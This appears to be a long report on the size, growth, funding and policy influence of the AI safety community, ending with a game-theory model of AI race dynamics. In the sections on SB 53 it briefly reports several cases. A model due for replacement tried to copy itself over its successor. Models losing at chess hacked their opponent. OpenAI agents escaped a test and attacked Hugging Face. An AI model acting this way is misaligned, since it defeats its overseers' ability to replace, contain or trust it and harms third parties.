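The AI bills that lawmakers proposed in late 2026 would all need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and such people are scarce. The best public count, from September 2025, puts the AI safety community, meaning people whose main work is reducing large-scale risks from AI, at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). About 600 did technical work, such as testing models or studying what happens inside them, and about 500 did non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. For comparison, Britain alone had about 690,900 FTEs in green jobs in 2023.

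### What the count misses

The count covers organisations found with Google and an AI research tool. The number of people working on safety at each one is a guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. The count includes 70 technical organisations, a few of which had closed, and 45 non-technical ones. The 1,100 is therefore an estimate of how many people work on safety at organisations known for it. It leaves out a university scientist who spends all her time making language models harder to misuse but calls herself a machine-learning researcher.

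Even some well-known organisations have more staff than the count suggests. The count includes 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, but someone who works there estimated 18 on technical work alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) isn't on the list, though it had 34 employees by spring 2026.

The count may miss more people at the AI companies than anywhere else. It includes about 105 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI in March 2026, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. Using her figure would add about 270 people and bring the total to nearly 1,400. But the column apparently doesn't define a safety role, so the 373 could include people who deal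 with spam and abusive users.

The count also overstates some organisations. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. It gives 10 to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no staff according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). Those notes come from a contractor who tried to map the whole field in spring 2026 for MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. The contractor kept finding the same names at several organisations, often because a funder had taken advisory posts at the groups he funded. This makes it easy to count one person three or four times.

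The omissions are probably larger than the double counting, so 1,100 is probably a low estimate for 2025. MATS planned to publish the contractor's results in a formal report later in 2026, but the report doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

### How fast the community is growing

In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. The community therefore appears to have grown from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year. Technical staff doubled, which is 26% a year, while non-technical staff increased fivefold, or 71% a year.

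Some of that growth came from counting researchers differently. In the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the 2022 post, the author explained that the Leverhulme Centre listed 21 research fellows but that many worked elsewhere, so he counted five. Three years later he counted 25. If about a quarter of those 25 were working on safety, as the staff member thought, the number of safety researchers at the centre had barely changed.

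The 2025 analysis also fits growth curves to the organisations' founding dates, giving growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Working backwards at those rates from 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in 2025 gives about 340 and 230 in 2022, a total of 570 rather than the original estimate of 400. From that starting point, total staff grew by 25% a year. Most of the difference is in non-technical staff, for whom the original estimate of 100 was probably much too low.

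But the fitted rates are too low, because the author assumed for simplicity that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind's 30 technical safety researchers, for example, appear in the data from 2010, the year the company began. The curves therefore show the founding of new organisations but not the growth of existing ones. The true rate is probably between 25% and 40% a year. At that rate, a count by the same method would give roughly 1,400 to 1,500 in autumn 2026.

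Published research has grown faster. Among 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, the share that a language model classified as AI safety research rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Some of this rise may be relabeling, since work on making models reliable is now easier to publish as safety research. It still suggests that the headcount misses a good deal of safety work in universities and companies.

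### Compared with the companies building AI

Olson's 373 people were 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. Safety staffing varied widely, with about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The contractor who worked for MATS was shocked by how little safety work xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were doing.

Three days after Olson's column appeared, news broke that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) gives the target as 8,000 employees, many of them in sales, product management and infrastructure. OpenAI would have to nearly double its safety staff to keep the same proportion. The company had about 300 employees in 2021, so reaching 8,000 would mean growing by more than 90% a year for five years. The safety community has grown quickly by most standards, but more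 slowly than OpenAI.

It isn't obvious that safety staff should grow as fast as sales staff. A fairer comparison would be with the researchers who make models more capable, but the companies don't publish one, or how they divide their spending. The gap between safety and capabilities research is almost certainly wider in money than in staff, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than most safety research. Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company with an estimated 50 employees, raised $3 billion in two years, more than all the main philanthropic funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026.

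### Who pays for safety work

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people working on it. One estimate put all spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists what each of the main funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

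| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 3% |
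| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | $53 million | 3% |

These totals are rough. They count some money twice, because some of the funders give to each other, and they leave out what governments and companies spend on their own safety teams. They also include some money for other subjects. In 2025, for instance, 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain, because by November the foundation still hadn't published a list of the grants it was finalising in June.

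Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. The couple therefore provides about half of the philanthropic money in the field. Their share has fallen, since Coefficient Giving alone accounted for 72% of the 2025 total. Even so, a project that Coefficient Giving won't fund can still struggle to find support elsewhere.

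Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving increased its funding because AI was progressing rapidly and it expected other donors to arrive soon. Its largest safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also awarded more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which had 10 full-time-equivalent staff in the 2025 count. Much of that money will presumably go on computing power and higher salaries as well as new staff.

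An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from July 2026, gives some reason to doubt that public attention brought in this money. All the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had long been interested in AI safety. Although AI had become far more prominent, few donors new to the cause were giving much. A few companies have made pledges since the September warnings. Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and the data company Mercor promised $5 million. Either plan could have been under way before the warnings.

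Funding may also compromise researchers' independence. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to be the field's second-largest funder, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a researcher it supports might hesitate to publish work that would hurt the company. To avoid such conflicts, Astralis, another funder, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates its shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

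### Employers, countries and fields

Independent non-profits employ a little over 40% of the staff at the technical AI safety organisations in the 2025 count, and university groups employ about 20%. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together employ about 15%, and smaller companies employ another 12%. Governments employ about 8%, nearly all of them at Britain's AI Security Institute. These shares are rough, and the companies' share would be larger with Olson's figures. Among non-technical staff, governments employ about one person in six, and the European Union's AI Office is the largest single employer, with an estimated 50 full-time-equivalent staff.

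Somewhat over half of the community is in the United States and between a fifth and a quarter is in Britain, going by where the organisations are based. Only about 4% of the community counted is in China, but a reader of the count pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety, so the real share must be higher.

Most technical researchers now study existing AI systems. About a fifth work on interpretability, which tries to explain what a model is doing by examining its internals, and about one in six work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Only about eight people in the count work for groups devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals. That research is closest to the question Bostrom raised in 2014 of how to control a machine much cleverer than people. The move away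 from it makes sense now that researchers have powerful systems to experiment on, but it leaves very few people working on a theory that would still apply to systems nobody has built yet.

The community has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator long associated with the movement, and the Centre for Effective Altruism started one of the smaller funds. These ties are strongest among funders and training programmes. They don't extend to everyone in the count, which also includes civil servants in Brussels and the AI Now Institute, whose researchers have mostly concentrated on harms that AI is already causing. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) describes the wider argument as one among many competing ideologies,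 not two sides. No one knows how many people in the community consider themselves effective altruists.

### Training programmes

People used to enter the field from programming jobs, straight from university, or through online communities that were early to discuss the dangers of AI. Researchers now usually enter through fellowships, which last weeks or months. A mentor supervises each newcomer's project, and the newcomer often receives a stipend. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for outsiders, notes that most of the programmes it lists don't require a doctorate or published research.

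Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* reports that GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, had 1,300 applicants for its 2026 winter fellowship. A low acceptance rate doesn't show how many people want to join the field, because one person can apply to ten programmes and be rejected by all of them. But with thousands of applications to read, selectors can't spend long on each, and they must sometimes turn away people who would have done well.

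Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 1,100 counted in the entire community in 2025. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If other programmes did as well, at least 1,600 of the 2026 graduates would need jobs in the field. At 40% annual growth, a community of 1,100 would add only about 440 people in a year.

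These numbers may be compatible, partly because some people do more than one fellowship, and others go back to a degree or take jobs at places the count doesn't cover. MATS is also unusually prestigious, so its graduates probably find jobs more often than graduates of short online programmes. Still, many of the 2026 graduates will presumably not find work in AI safety unless the new money creates jobs much faster than in the past.

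### The people who are hard to hire

Organisations complain of a shortage of staff despite the many graduates available, because the graduates are mostly junior researchers and there are too few experienced people to supervise them. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that this shortage of supervisors made employers extremely selective, because they could only hire juniors who needed little help. AI was making the problem worse, because a newcomer has to be better to be worth hiring as models take over simpler research tasks.

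Research managers are especially hard to find. They need to know enough to notice when a project is going wrong, but they don't have to be brilliant researchers.

Policy employers seem to most want experienced political operators and people who understand both the technology and how governments work. Some government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. Roughly 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy work, and together they probably produce a few hundred graduates a year. At least a few of these fellowships left places unfilled, perhaps because suitable applicants were rare.

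Operations covers everything from payroll to recruitment. An operations job can attract hundreds of applicants and none the employer wants, particularly when the job requires a senior manager who also knows the field. Applicants are usually either committed but junior, or experienced managers with no particular interest in AI risk. Not having a head of operations can hold back a whole organisation, since someone has to hire new researchers and arrange their pay before they can start. Pay and status may be part of the problem, because a technical researcher in this field can earn as much as the person running the organisation, with less responsibility.

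The evidence for these shortages is fairly weak. Much of it comes from interviews and the impressions of a few organisations, and there is very little recent public data on policy jobs. Employers in most fields also say they can't find good people. But the shortage of grantmakers is well documented. An estimate from early 2026 put their number at 30 to 60 worldwide, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. It has responded by making larger grants and requiring fewer people to approve them. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety.

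Some funders are trying to recruit mid-career professionals. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, had made 95 grants by 1 November 2026 to help people switch to full-time work on AI safety or on preventing biological disasters. The grants averaged about $59,000, roughly enough for an experienced professional to leave a job and spend some months learning the field. At that rate, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion could pay for nearly 17,000 people to change careers, but most of them would have nobody to supervise them.

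## How does the safety community influence policy?

The AI safety community is small, yet groups within it sponsored California's SB 53, the 2025 law that New York and Illinois later drew on for their own laws. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) cites an estimate that only 15 full-time equivalents work on AI safety legislation in California. Most lawmakers have no staff who specialise in AI, so people who can offer a draft bill, a test result or a trained assistant may have far more influence than would be expected from such a small group.

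### Fellows and technical staff

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or the federal government.

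By October 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, according to a Politico investigation described in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

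Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Blumenthal's case doesn't fit that fear very well, since he had just proposed licensing AI developers, one of the more restrictive ideas at the time, though it didn't become law. A senator who takes on an AI fellow is presumably already interested in AI, so the placements are weak evidence that fellows change what senators do.

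Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replied that its programme doesn't pursue particular policy goals and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This only partly answers the criticism, because people who worry about catastrophic risk may be more likely to apply. Any influence could also last well beyond the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

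Government bodies recruit from the safety community. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety at the institute that later became CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose staff tested GPT-4 before its release. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53, now employs Michael Chen, a former Oxford researcher who helped write a guide to implementing the law.

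### Evidence that lawmakers cite

Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries helped write Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, and lawmakers in California and New York soon used it. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) quotes the report's warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI". In an analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) used the report's categories of risk and its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may prove useless but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

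Much of the committee's other evidence on loss of control came from small safety organisations. Its analysis describes tests by Apollo Research, in which a model due for replacement tried to copy itself over its successor, and by Palisade Research, in which models that were losing at chess hacked their opponent. It also quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The citations show what evidence legislators had, but not whether it persuaded them. The state Senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to 0.

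In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. He then asked a group of academics to provide a better basis for policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and outsiders would check those disclosures.

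Supporters of SB 53 said the bill would carry out the review's recommendations. Business groups opposed to the bill quoted the review's warning against regulating developers by size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can also build risky models. In September 2025, legislators ignored the review on two points when they exempted more companies based on revenue and removed the independent audits from the bill.

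### What opponents removed from SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to pay for independent audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

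Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which focused on transparency. Its official sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help to write it. Encode AI (2025) welcomed amendments in July that added much of what the review had recommended. Legislators narrowed the bill in early September after industry opposition, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

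In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores pushed the RAISE Act through the legislature in June. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In December she replaced the bill's text with wording almost identical to SB 53 (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025)). Industry lobbyists had argued that companies needed uniform state laws.

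Gounardes and Bores won some of their provisions back. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and must report when they reasonably believe one has happened. New York will also have a dedicated office to oversee developers. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

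| | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory independent audits | From 2030 | No | See below | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Test for the strictest duties | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Computing cost | Revenue over $500 million |
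| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Two law firms' summaries of the RAISE Act differ on audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the act's requirements. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes only a duty to explain how the company uses outside assessors.

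In both states, opponents removed the provisions that would have let outsiders check a company's work or prevent a release. Companies must still publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents. These requirements may be more useful than they sound. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote to legislators that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without it competition might tempt them to do less.

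Legislators also limited some kinds of reportable incident under SB 53 to those that cause actual harm, so a loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. This cut was less prominent than others, but it may matter a great deal. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody is known to have been hurt. The company therefore probably had no duty under the law to report the incident, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act defines incidents in almost the same way.

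Some of the measures that opponents had removed came back after the alarm of autumn 2026. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, Moses reports. The groups that had argued for these measures in 2024 and 2025, and lost, already had wording for them. But the draft Great American AI Act would override the state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

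### Employees who speak out

Warnings from inside the companies can get lawmakers' attention faster than an expert review. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 alarmed members of Congress within days, though they passed no legislation. Speaking out can also cost employees money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI later stopped requiring the promise. *AI 2027*, a scenario he then co-wrote about rapid AI progress, appears in the footnotes of the committee's analysis of SB 53.

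SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation. Business groups argued that existing law protected whistleblowers who reported illegal acts, and that the test of "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective. Bommasani and colleagues had anticipated the first argument, pointing out that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be doing something dangerous without breaking any law.

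The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices something alarming might not qualify. Contractors lost their protection in the September cuts, which excludes many of the outside testers companies hire to look for dangerous behaviour. Employees also have to report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone responsible within the company, so a public warning like Coxon's would not be protected.

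### Why a small group can win, and what it lacks

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. A self-interested member of a group will pay for a campaign alone only if their own share of the benefit is greater than the campaign's cost. If an AI safety law were worth $1 billion to California's 39 million residents, each would gain about $26 on average, so hardly anyone would take a day off work to lobby for it. A company that expected the law to cost it $20 million could sensibly spend $1 million on weakening it.

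The theory predicts that AI companies will organise easily and the public won't. New York's sponsors said that technology companies and investors had spent millions trying to block or weaken the RAISE Act. It is less obvious why the safety community organises, because its members gain no more from a safer world than anyone else. Mancur Olson thought that groups could overcome this problem by rewarding only contributors, and the community can offer salaries, friendships and status. It also has rich donors who care about the benefit to everyone, which in effect makes *F* equal to 1 for them. People who already agree about the danger can also settle on a position quickly.

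The safety community has little electoral influence because few people vote on AI. Hochul therefore had little reason to fear losing an election when she at first treated her rewrite of the RAISE Act as a final offer. The community also has few people to spare for new regulators, which would have to recruit from much the same pool as the groups now drafting bills and testing models.

The safety community's range of views is also narrow, at least among effective altruists. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. A group like this may not notice when its arguments sound strange to a conservative or a trade unionist. It is also easy for opponents to attack. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism,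 not effective altruism", and one of its senior officials called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

### Donors, jobs and independence

Attacking a movement's politics doesn't answer its arguments about AI. But donors do influence which arguments are heard, because they decide which groups can afford staff. Holly Elmore, of the campaign group PauseAI US, has complained that effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with the AI companies. If she is right, donors have made the community more moderate, which is nearly the opposite of what Trump's officials allege.

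Jobs create a similar problem, because someone who may want to work at Anthropic next year has a reason not to recommend what Anthropic would strongly oppose. The Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), names 18 writers and advisers. By the time it appeared in November 2026, one had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and two to Coefficient Giving. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who moved to Anthropic, had also co-led Newsom's review. These moves don't show that anyone softened their advice, and companies and governments both need people who understand the subject. But outsiders can't tell whether the prospect of a job affected the advice.

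Critics suspect that the industry is running the campaign for regulation. Lazzaro described the 2023 fellowships as an attempt by "Silicon Valley forces" to sway officials from the inside. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a narrower claim about one company's allies. The broader charge is hard to reconcile with SB 53, because the trade associations representing the largest technology companies opposed the bill or demanded changes. The bill's sponsors had also backed audits, which most companies would rather avoid. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gave no one emergency powers to deal with an imminent catastrophe.

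The suspicion about Anthropic is harder to dismiss. The company was the only leading developer on the committee's list of SB 53's supporters, and by its own account the law required little that it wasn't already doing. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and uses that definition to decide which risks a company must write about. Anthropic's 2026 federal draft uses almost the same figures to decide when officials may block a model, a purpose for which they are much less suitable.

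Several proposals in Congress would rely on independent verification organisations to test models, but strict rules on independence could exclude METR and Apollo Research, two of the most experienced testing groups. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes draft conditions that might require testers to be for-profit, to refuse money from funders linked to AI companies, or to wait before hiring the companies' former staff. It would probably be better to make testers disclose their funding and keep former AI company staff off work on their old employer's models.

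### Present harms and the split among researchers

Researchers on AI ethics mostly study harms that have already happened, such as biased facial recognition and the exploitation of workers who label data. Many distrust the people who warn about extinction. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing. They called instead for regulation to enforce transparency.

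Two years later, both sides could support a transparency law, SB 53. The bill's list of supporters has more than 50 entries, while only nine organisations are listed as opposing it or wanting it amended. The supporters include the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, but also the state's federation of labour unions, Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for her audits of bias in facial recognition, co-wrote Newsom's review.

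The alliance was partly a trade. SB 53 also set up a consortium, with seats for unions and for ethicists or other public-interest advocates, to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The University of California, which would probably host the cluster, supported the bill. But the main provisions address only catastrophic risk, not bias or job losses, so critics who say that this agenda neglects present harms could fairly cite SB 53. The safety groups could reply that they didn't stop anyone from passing a separate law on those subjects. The alliance might not survive a proposal that made the two sides compete for money or legislative time.

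### Quiet advice or public campaigns

MIRI and PauseAI want much more than transparency. MIRI argues for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, and PauseAI organises protests for a pause. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as MIRI believes, publishing a safety plan before building it achieves very little. An adviser who asks only for what a senator already considers realistic may also leave the senator thinking the danger is moderate.

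The best evidence for public campaigning comes from Britain. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI's British branch accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises. ControlAI, which combines private briefings with a public statement, has won the support of about twice as many parliamentarians. In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ethanelasky considers the only federal proposal that goes much further than the others. None of these efforts has produced a binding law.

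People who prefer quiet advice can point to laws they helped win in three states with very few staff, and can argue that someone who demands a worldwide halt may not get a second meeting. In California, passing SB 53 did not use up the demand for a stronger law, which is the usual objection to accepting a weak one. Within a year of signing it, the governor was considering compulsory outside checks, though it was a national scare that prompted him.

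Some people hope that radical campaigners help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical activists could increase support for moderates in the same movement. The effect came from radical tactics, such as blocking traffic or destroying property, rather than from radical demands. PauseAI's demands are radical but its protests are mostly peaceful and lawful, so the experiments give little reason to expect that it makes groups like Encode more popular.

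Both strategies depend on having a draft ready when politicians suddenly want one. SB 53's sponsors had been refining theirs since SB 1047 was vetoed, but people who want a halt still disagree about what to propose. ethanelasky lists MIRI's treaty, ControlAI's draft bill and the Center for AI Policy's Responsible AI Act, and wants their supporters to debate the differences in public before a large accident leaves Congress looking for something to pass.

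## Why is it hard for rival developers to slow down together?

Many people who build advanced AI think it is dangerous and would prefer to go slower. In a July 2026 statement, employees of leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff, and may make the world hardly any safer if its rivals carry on. A simple game-theory model shows when this pressure is strong enough to keep companies from slowing down.

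### A two-company race

Suppose two equally capable companies can each race or hold back. Leadership in advanced AI is worth 1. A company that races alone takes the whole prize, while companies that make the same choice get half each. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, with probability *q*₁ if one company races and *q*₂ if both do. If neither races, assume for now that there is no risk. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each company a further *L*, whoever caused it. A company's expected payoff is

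(1 − *q*) × share − *qL*

where *q* is the probability of catastrophe given what both companies do.

If both companies hold back, each gets ½. A company that races while its rival holds back gets (1 − *q*₁) − *q*₁*L*, or 1 − *q*₁(1 + *L*). Mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither company gains by abandoning it alone, when ½ ≥ 1 − *q*₁(1 + *L*), which rearranges to *q*₁ ≥ 1/(2(1 + *L*)). If the companies think they would lose four times the prize's value in a catastrophe (*L* = 4), *q*₁ must be at least 10%.

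The table gives one company's payoff with *L* = 4, for a low and a high pair of perceived risks.

| Company | Rival | Payoff | *q*₁ = 5%, *q*₂ = 8% | *q*₁ = 12%, *q*₂ = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | ½ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Holds back | 1 − *q*₁(1 + *L*) | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Holds back | Races | −*q*₁*L* | −0.20 | −0.48 |
| Races | Races | (1 − *q*₂)/2 − *q*₂*L* | 0.14 | −0.31 |

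With the low risks, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.75 rather than 0.50 if the rival holds back, and 0.14 rather than −0.20 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 0.14, although each would have got 0.50 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With the high risks, a company does best to hold back if its rival holds back (0.50 against 0.40), but to race if its rival races (−0.31 against −0.48). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. If both companies race, each expects to lose 0.31, so both would be better off if nobody had invented the technology, but a company that stopped alone would expect to lose 0.48.

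Shared belief in the risk therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even in the stag hunt, a company needs to be fairly sure that its rival will hold back. If it puts the probability of that at *p*, holding back is worth 0.50*p* − 0.48(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 0.40*p* − 0.31(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above about 63%, so two companies that both fear a catastrophe will still race if each is only 60% confident that the other will hold back.

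The amount of risk that racing adds matters a lot. If there were a 5% chance of catastrophe even when both companies held back, the threshold for *q*₁ would rise from 10% to 14.5%. An executive who thinks AI is very dangerous might still race if she thinks most of the danger will exist whether or not she races.

The danger added by a second racer matters too. With *q*₁ at 12%, a company would hold back even against a racing rival if *q*₂ were above about 22%. But if a second racer added no danger, a company would always race when its rival did, because its chance of losing *L* would be the same either way, and so the size of *L* wouldn't matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players such as the United States and China, and its core finding is a similar "cancellation effect". The paper concludes that even a serious AI accident wouldn't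 stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. That seems too pessimistic if an accident convinces both sides that a second racer greatly increases the danger.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, makes a closely related argument using a game in which nobody gets a prize if nobody builds superintelligence. Mutual restraint is stable at a 10% risk of doom if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if it is at least 99 times as bad. In the two-company game above, these thresholds would be half as high, because companies that hold back still share the prize later. Other things being equal, developers should find it easier to agree to delay the technology than to give it up for good.

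### Five factors that favour cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. These factors correspond to the quantities in the game.

| Factor | What it means | In the stag hunt above |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Confidence that the rival will cooperate | At least 63% needed |
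| Shared upside | A good result if both cooperate | 0.50 |
| Low exposure | A small loss from cooperating alone | −0.48 |
| Low advantage | A small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival | 0.40 |
| Shared downside | A bad result if neither cooperates | −0.31 |

How much confidence a company needs in its rival depends heavily on whether the winner takes everything. If a company that held back alone could still keep even a tenth of the prize, perhaps because some customers preferred a safer product, it would need only about 30% confidence instead of 63%. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneer, because they can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. They assume at least a moderate advantage from being first in order to study the more worrying case.

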